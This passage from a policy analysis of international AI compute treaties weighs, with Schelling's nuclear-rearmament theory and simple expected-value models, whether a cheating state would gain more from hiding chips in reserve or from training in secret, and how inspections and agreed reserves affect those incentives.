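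Another disadvantage of limiting hardware is that hidden chips keep their relative value. A million hidden chips would still be 0.5 per cent of the world's stock in 2040, whereas continued building would have reduced that share to 0.00005 per cent. One of Plan A's authors made a similar point in reply to a proposal to dismantle the whole chip supply chain. The author wrote that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little under Plan A, but might gain a real advantage in a world that had given up its chips and still couldn't agree on how to restart AI research safely. The author didn't think either approach was obviously better.

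The next table compares the value of hidden chips to China under different treaty terms. The MIRI row uses China's approximate stock at the end of 2025 and assumes that China holds all 500,000 H100e, the upper end of Aaron Scher's guess. The other rows start from a world stock of 200 million.

| Treaty terms | China's other chips when the deal ends | Hidden chips | Added by hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
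| Plan A in 2040, nobody destroys the data centres | 400 billion | 1 million | 0.00025% |
| Plan A in 2040, destruction with full cold storage | 16 million | 1 million | 6% |
| Hardware frozen when the deal begins | 16 million | 1 million | 6% |
| MIRI's draft, signed soon, declared chips kept | 2 million | 500,000 | 25% |
| All declared chips dismantled | None | 1 million | Everything |

If the destruction worked perfectly and cold storage held the whole pre-deal stock, Plan A would leave China with as many chips as a hardware freeze would. But Plan A is riskier, because during a crisis its countries would have to destroy an enormous stock of chips that they would never have built under a freeze.

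MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, is closer to Davidson's alternative, but it also restricts software progress. It controls chip production as well as existing chips, so the parties could keep the declared stock near its starting level. If the treaty collapsed, rivals would have far fewer chips and fewer unused algorithms than under Plan A, though a state that left abruptly could still use its declared chips immediately.

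Plan S, AI Futures Project's version of a near-total pause, is less strict about chip production. It lets factories keep expanding slowly under regulation, so a long pause could still end with much more computing power than it began with.

Scher and colleagues expect to postpone superintelligence for potentially decades, so their plan especially needs a treaty that lasts. If AI Futures Project's 50 per cent risk of breakdown or serious damage applied to every decade, a treaty would have a one-in-eight chance of lasting 30 years intact. That estimate was not for MIRI's draft, and countries frightened enough to sign the draft might be more determined to keep to it. Still, one of Plan A's forecasters guesses that a full pause would be more likely to deteriorate than Plan A, because it would produce less of the technology that could stabilise a deal.

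Splitting the rules between several treaties could reduce the damage if a deal collapses. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the START limits came from separate agreements. The IAEA continued to operate after New START expired in 2026. If a compute deal had a separate agreement for registering and inspecting chips, that agreement might also survive the end of the limits on training. Rivals would still know where most of the declared chips were, and inspectors could keep looking for hidden ones.

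## Holding chips or training in secret

A state with hidden chips can run them in secret or save them for the day the treaty ends. Few people have written about this choice for AI. Nuclear strategists have long studied the related question of how states would behave if they gave up their weapons but could still rebuild them. The economist Thomas Schelling, who shaped much of American thinking on nuclear war, published on it in 1962 and 2009.

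### Schelling's race to rearm

By 2009 four senior American statesmen, including Henry Kissinger, had made abolishing nuclear weapons a respectable goal. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) asked why anyone should expect such a world to be safer than one with a few weapons left. There were no nuclear weapons in 1939, and the war that began that year led to their development. After abolition, the former nuclear powers would still know how to build the weapons. He expected them to keep some hidden material too, since enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator.

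If a major war then looked likely, each government would expect the others to start rebuilding, so it would start too. The first to finish a few bombs might use them on its enemies' laboratories and stores, or threaten to do so unless they let inspectors in to dismantle everything. Schelling imagined "a nervous world" in which a dozen or so countries had hair-trigger plans to rebuild and lists of each other's facilities to attack.

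How nervous a country would be depends on how much advantage a head start gives. If a country that finished a month late could still defend itself, it could wait to see whether an alarm was real. Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026) reprints a passage from *Arms and Influence* in which Schelling argues that the most dangerous situation is when both sides expect to win by moving early and lose by moving late. His example was 1914, when railways and army reserves made mobilisation hard and dangerous to stop once it had begun.

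The leads calculated earlier for a compute treaty range from nothing to more than a year, and people disagree about how much even a few months would matter. Replying to a critic of Plan A, AI Futures Project wrote that a gap of a few months could be fatal. The critic wasn't sure that even an eight-month lead would make the US dominant, or that China would see the danger if it did. A compute treaty could survive many false alarms if the critic is right, but if AI Futures Project is right, a modest reserve might be enough to start the kind of race Schelling feared.

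Tom Davidson's dry tinder objection, in his essay for Forethought, is the argument about AI closest to Schelling's, because a country that feared a rival's secret breakout would be tempted to move first. Davidson writes about declared chips, but the same fear could apply to hidden ones if there were enough of them.

Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, replied to Schelling that governments could resist the urge to strike first. That is a reasonable point about bombing, which is an enormous step for any government, but a state worried about a rival's chips could respond by starting its own training run, which is much easier to order. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, makes the more general criticism that Schelling and his colleagues relied on a simplistic history of surprise attacks and arms races. Schelling's account of rearmament is plausible at each step but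 untested, because no group of states has ever given up nuclear weapons and then raced to rebuild them.

### Latency and promises about the future

Nuclear latency is the ability to build a weapon quickly. In 1976, two years after India exploded a nuclear device, Schelling compared asking whether India had the bomb to asking whether Switzerland had an army. He answered that Switzerland didn't really have one, but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. The United States had needed about five years to build its first two weapons, but in 2009 Schelling thought India might need a few weeks or less to produce more, depending on how ready it kept its people and supplies. He thought the useful answer was a schedule of how many weapons a government could produce by when.

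Analysts could draw up a similar schedule for a compute treaty, showing how large a training run each state could finish by each date after the treaty collapsed. A state with a reserve of 500,000 H100e ready to start could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP by day 59. But a state's speed would usually depend mostly on things it could have legally, such as declared chips, chip factories, engineers and empty data centres, so it can be very close to a frontier run without cheating.

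Latency also makes it hard to trust promises. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which two states would both gain from a bargain today but neither can guarantee that it will want to keep it later. A government with a short breakout time may intend never to use it, but its rival has to consider what a different government might do in ten years. Davidson worries about this for Plan A, because presidents change and popular support for a pause may fade. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting. Even if that interest led to a treaty, it would not bind their successors.

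States can make such promises more believable by putting something valuable within their rival's reach. The draft treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It would do this by moving chips into declared facilities, where other parties could check that they were switched off and could more easily destroy them if the owner kept breaking the treaty. Hidden chips weaken this arrangement because rivals can't reach them.

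### Comparing the two choices

A simple calculation shows what the choice between holding chips and training on them depends on. Let h be the chance that others detect a reserve before the treaty ends, and t the chance that they detect secret training. The chance that the treaty collapses is q. V is the value of a head start after a collapse, W is the value of a secretly trained AI model, and L is the penalty for being caught. Then:

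value of holding = (1 − h) × q × V − h × L

value of training = (1 − t) × (W + q × V) − t × L

A state that obeys the treaty gets zero. The term q × V appears in both lines because chips that are already running are also available for a breakout. Training in secret therefore gives a state everything that holding chips does, plus a trained model. Its only disadvantage here is a higher risk of detection.

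Suppose q is 0.5, h is 0.1, V is 10, W is 8 and L is 20. These numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Holding is then worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20, or 2.5. Training is worth 13 − 33t, which is more than 2.5 if t is below about 0.32. In this example, the state should leave its chips switched off only if secret training is more than three times as likely as a reserve to be detected.

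Rearranging the two formulas gives a more useful test. Holding is better when:

(1 − t) ÷ (1 − h) < (q × V + L) ÷ (W + q × V + L)

The right-hand side is 25 ÷ 33 in the example, or about 76 per cent, so holding the chips is better if running them would expose at least 24 per cent of the stocks that would have stayed secret in storage. Risks that come before the choice do not affect this comparison. For example, a smuggler might be arrested while buying the chips, whatever the state planned to do with them. Evidence about smuggling therefore helps to show whether a state should cheat, but is little help in deciding whether it should store the chips or use them.

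The next table varies the chance of collapse and the value of the secret model, keeping the other inputs the same. The last three columns give the detection risk below which training is the best choice.

| Chance of collapse | Value of holding | Training is best below (W = 2) | Training is best below (W = 8) | Training is best below (W = 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.1 | 13% | 31% | 46% |
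| 25% | 0.25 | 17% | 34% | 47% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 17% | 32% | 45% |
| 90% | 6.1 | 16% | 29% | 42% |

In the top row, holding chips loses value, so the alternative to training is obeying the treaty. In the other rows, the chance of collapse hardly affects the choice between holding and training, because a collapse makes both more valuable. It does strongly affect whether a reserve is worth having at all. The value of the secret model makes no difference to a state that only holds chips, but it largely determines how much risk of detection a state should accept in order to train.

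Holding chips and training in secret also require different penalties to deter them. With a 10 per cent chance of detection and an even chance of collapse, the penalty L would have to reach 45 to deter holding chips. If secret training had a 40 per cent chance of detection, a penalty of 19.5 would deter it. A treaty would have to threaten a punishment more than twice as large for holding unused chips as for secret training, and governments might find that hard to justify.

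### How much evidence there is for each input

The Plan A forecasts, which rest only on expert judgement, imply about a 25 per cent risk of outright collapse over ten years. At that risk, holding chips is barely worthwhile in the table. But a state with a reserve can also end the treaty itself. If it could leave whenever it liked, q would effectively be 1, holding chips would be worth 7 and the cut-off for training in secret would fall to 29 per cent.

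The physical evidence on detection suggests that t is higher than h, but nobody has measured the difference. It is probably small for a project with a few thousand chips and larger for one with hundreds of thousands.

Both detection risks also build up over time. If secret training had a 5 per cent chance of being detected each year, the cumulative chance would pass 32 per cent in the eighth year. For a chip reserve with a 1 per cent yearly risk, it would reach about 10 per cent after ten years. A state that expected the treaty to collapse early could therefore prefer to train in secret, while one that expected it to last might do better to hold chips or obey the treaty.

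Estimates of how many days a reserve saves are fairly reliable once the number of other chips is known. The value of those days, V, is uncertain because it depends on whether a few months would be decisive, which is still disputed. The penalty is just as uncertain, because a deadlocked council under MIRI's draft might impose nothing.

W has the least evidence behind it. AI Futures Project expects small covert projects to progress slowly under Plan A, so W may be low for such projects. A secretly trained model could still be useful long before it was decisive. The treaty's authorities could learn more by running a small, closely supervised project with as many chips as they thought a cheat might have, but they would then be doing the research the treaty was meant to prevent.

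The calculation leaves out the price of the chips because the state pays it either way. At the prices in the Supermicro smuggling case, 500,000 H100e would cost about $9 billion.

### Is readiness the main reason to cheat?

Nobody seems to have argued in print that a state's main gain from hiding AI chips would be a fast start after the treaty collapses. Plan A's forecasters mostly study projects that run their chips. MIRI writes about both secret projects and breakout, but its main worry about breakout is that a state would take over the chips it had declared. One of Plan A's authors comes closer in a remark about hidden chips in a world without a chip industry, but the remark is about a covert project, not an idle stock.

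There is still a good case for readiness. While the treaty holds, a secret project has to compete with everything that declared chips can legally do, and it has to stay small enough to escape notice. The same chips could be much more useful when the treaty ends if everyone else has lost theirs. In the earlier examples without declared chips, the reserve saved more than four months if the factories were damaged and 16 months if they had stopped for a year. Storing chips also leaves a state free to train on them later, while a secret training run can't be undone once people have witnessed it.

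The case for holding chips is weak if the treaty lets the rest of the world keep building, because the chips become outdated. Under any treaty, holding also leaves staff short of practice, since a team guarding a warehouse learns almost nothing about how a cluster fails or which methods work at scale, as engineers on a secret project would. If lost practice and slow installation halved the value of the reserve's head start, V would be 5 for a state that held chips and 10 for one that trained on them. Holding would then be worth only 0.25, and training would be better at any detection risk below 39 per cent.

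A government could also use a secret model for weapons research, cyberattacks or designing better AI without waiting for a collapse that might never come. The model would be easy to copy and hide, so the state might keep it even after inspectors found the chips. If the state kept the full value of W in that case, training would be better than holding chips at any detection risk below 42 per cent.

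But the state would have to use the model without being detected. A burst of unusually good cyberattacks would make rivals suspicious, and so would a scientific advance that its declared AI systems couldn't have produced. Private uses such as military planning would be safer, though harder to turn into a lasting lead. The less the state uses the model, the closer W comes to zero, and at zero the model is only a reserve, like a stock of hidden chips.

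If a strict treaty removes declared chips and freezes the frontier, a cheating state seems to gain more from holding hidden chips ready for a breakout than from training in secret. Secret training looks better if the treaty lasts a long time and the state can use the models it trains. Under a treaty that leaves millions of declared chips running, a small hidden stock is of little use for either purpose.

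### Combining the two

A state could also do both in turn, training for a couple of years, then storing the finished model on disks and switching the chips off. We can assume a ten-year treaty, the yearly detection risks above (5 per cent for training and 1 per cent for storage) and the same values for everything else.

| Plan over ten years | Chance of detection | Value to the state |
|---|---|---|
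| Hold throughout | 10% | 2.6 |
| Train throughout | 40% | −0.2 |
| Train for two years, then hold (first two years give half of W) | 17% | 4.1 |
| Train for two years, then hold (first two years give a fifth of W) | 17% | 2.2 |

Training first is better than holding throughout if the first two years produce more than about 27 per cent of what ten years would. That seems plausible for a state whose main aim is one strong model, and less so for one that needs a long research programme. The calculation somewhat favours training first, because it assumes that the risk falls to 1 per cent as soon as the chips stop, even though people who worked on the project would still know about it.

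The state could instead store half its chips and train on the other half, but the discovery of one half could easily lead inspectors to the other. In the original example, training on all the chips would be worth 4.75 if it had a 25 per cent chance of detection. Dividing them would be worth −0.4 if the smaller project were just as easy to find and brought half the benefit. The smaller project's detection risk would have to fall to about 5 per cent for the two plans to be worth the same. A state might get near that figure by running only a few thousand chips, but it would then get less than half the benefit.

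In game theory, a mixed strategy means choosing at random so that an opponent can't plan for the choice. Suppose inspectors who searched only for stored chips would find a reserve 25 per cent of the time and a secret training project 10 per cent of the time. If they searched only for working sites, they would find a reserve 5 per cent of the time and a training project 50 per cent of the time. A state that always stored its chips would soon face inspectors searching only for stores. It would then lose 1.25 on average by holding chips, but gain 9.7 by training in secret.

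If the detection risks changed steadily between those two extremes, inspectors would do best to put about 60 per cent of their effort into working sites. Holding and training would then be worth the same to the state, about 1.8. Governments are unlikely to choose at random on something this important, but inspectors who can't predict the choice still have to look for both. In this example the state still gains by cheating, so deterring it would also take a heavier penalty or more inspectors.

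### Secrecy and deterrence

Schelling wondered whether former nuclear powers would let others know that they could rebuild quickly. Saddam Hussein may have wanted others to believe that he had nuclear weapons, and Israel has made its own an open secret. Schelling suggested that a state could deter its rivals from rearming by making clear that it would immediately rearm too. A Hudson Institute paper on nuclear abolition also discusses ways to deter breakout from a ban. Such deterrence works only if rivals know roughly what the state could do.

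A chip reserve therefore can't deter a breakout while it stays secret. Gavin says Schelling saw military power in the nuclear age as something that states threaten to use more than they actually use. By that standard, a reserve that nobody knows about has little value. The Soviet germ-weapon factories also couldn't deter anyone while they were secret.

The owner could hint that it has a reserve. If rivals suspected one but couldn't prove it, they might hesitate to leave the treaty, and the owner might escape punishment. But hinting would also give inspectors a reason to look harder. In the example, holding the reserve stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection passes 20 per cent, so a state with a 10 per cent risk could let that risk double at most. The gain from deterrence would have to outweigh the added risk. Hints are also likely to encourage rivals to build their own reserves,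 which would erase the owner's head start.

A state might reveal its chips only in a crisis, when the treaty was nearly dead and the penalty no longer mattered much. That could persuade a rival not to break out, but it could equally persuade the rival that the race had already begun. Schelling described a similar difficulty with nuclear forces. He argued that a country's preparations in a crisis should be either invisible, so that they don't alarm the enemy, or so visible that the enemy can see when nobody is making them. Moving hidden chips into a data centre meets neither condition, because rivals might notice trucks and power lines without being able to tell how many chips were involved.

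### Hoarding out of suspicion

A state might also hide chips only to be safe, rather than to get ahead, because it expected its rival to cheat. Schelling thought a "responsible" government would make sure it had fissile material for a crisis, and would have to assume that other responsible governments were doing the same.

Suppose such a state gains nothing from a lead, and that a reserve of its own would fully protect it against a rival's. Let p be the chance, in its opinion, that the rival has hidden chips, and D the harm of facing that rival without any. Then:

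value of defensive holding = (1 − h) × p × q × D − h × L

With the same values as before and D at 10, hoarding is worthwhile if p is above 44 per cent. If the state thinks defeat would be three times as bad, the threshold falls to 15 per cent. A government that believes the first breakout could be decisive would therefore need very little suspicion to start hiding chips.

This resembles the stag hunt, a story from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but each will run after a rabbit if he thinks another is about to. Similarly, two states may both prefer a world without reserves, and neither may be greedy, yet each may keep a reserve because it suspects the other will. Each will then see the other's hidden chips as proof that it was right to keep its own.

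Once both states have reserves, the treaty is in more danger. If each reserve has a 10 per cent chance of detection, there is a 19 per cent chance that someone finds at least one of them. If any discovery ended the treaty, its chance of surviving would fall from 50 per cent to about 40 per cent. The greater risk of collapse would give both sides more reason to hoard.

Honest states could set this off too. If China truthfully declared 660,000 smuggled H100e, Epoch AI's median estimate, American analysts still couldn't rule out another 940,000, which would take the total to the top of Epoch's range. They might ask to search military sites, and China might refuse for ordinary military reasons. The refusal would look like evidence of a reserve, and the treaty could fail without anyone finding a hidden chip.

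Better records before the treaty would help most. An amnesty for late declarations might also help, because a state that had hidden chips out of fear could hand them over without facing the full penalty. A state that wanted a lead would have no reason to accept.

### Would equal reserves reassure both sides?

If two states have equal reserves, neither gets a head start from them, so one could argue that small reserves on both sides are harmless or even useful as insurance.

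Secret reserves can't reassure anyone in this way, because neither side knows whether the reserves are equal. Each is more likely to plan for the largest stock the other could have. Equal reserves may not be fair either. If China had fewer other chips, as it would after declared chips were destroyed under Plan A, the US would probably see equal reserves as a gain for China.

Agreed reserves that inspectors can count are more promising, but small ones have the same weakness as small amounts of cold storage under Plan A. Suppose each side has an agreed reserve and one side secretly has 100,000 H100e more. The table shows how long each side would need to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP if both started on the same day.

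| Agreed reserve on each side | Honest state finishes | Cheating state finishes | Lead from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 H100e | 585 days | 195 days | 390 days |
| 200,000 H100e | 146 days | 98 days | 49 days |
| 1 million H100e | 29 days | 27 days | 3 days |

Nuclear strategists similarly worry that when arsenals are very small, a few hidden warheads could change the balance. Larger reserves would reduce the problem, but two reserves of a million H100e would cost roughly $35 billion at the prices in the Supermicro case, and the owners would have to leave them idle. Schelling (1960) complained in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* that officials still talked as though disarmament could only save money. Governments might likewise need reminding that arms control can cost money before they pay for chips they have agreed not to use.

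Even large, equal reserves wouldn't deter the way nuclear weapons do, because a country can use a chip reserve to join a race but not to retaliate. If finishing a few days earlier were decisive, then between two countries with equal reserves, the one that started first would have the advantage, and whether the chips were already installed or still in crates could matter more than how many there were.

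Agreed reserves would also be easy to attack. Schelling criticised plans to store warheads away from their missiles for this reason. An enemy could disable the weapon by destroying the warhead, the missile or the route between them, and inspections would reveal where the warheads were. A chip reserve in a warehouse has the same problem, since an enemy could hit the chips, the data centre meant to receive them or its power supply. A government might therefore keep a second, secret reserve in case it lost the agreed one.

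Some of these dangers would be smaller if the parties had settled in advance what each could do after a violation. In his work on nuclear abolition for Brookings (2012), Michael O'Hanlon calls for clear rules on how major powers might rearm if someone broke the ban. Schelling had a similar idea, which he thought "might, just might" work. The rivals would agree to rebuild small arsenals together instead of racing, under the inspections they had already set up for disarmament.

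A compute treaty could similarly let both sides bring an agreed number of chips back into use at the same pace, with inspectors watching. A state afraid of falling behind could then respond to a violation without abandoning every limit. But the inspectors would have to stay through the crisis, and a government with a hidden reserve would want them gone before it started moving its chips.
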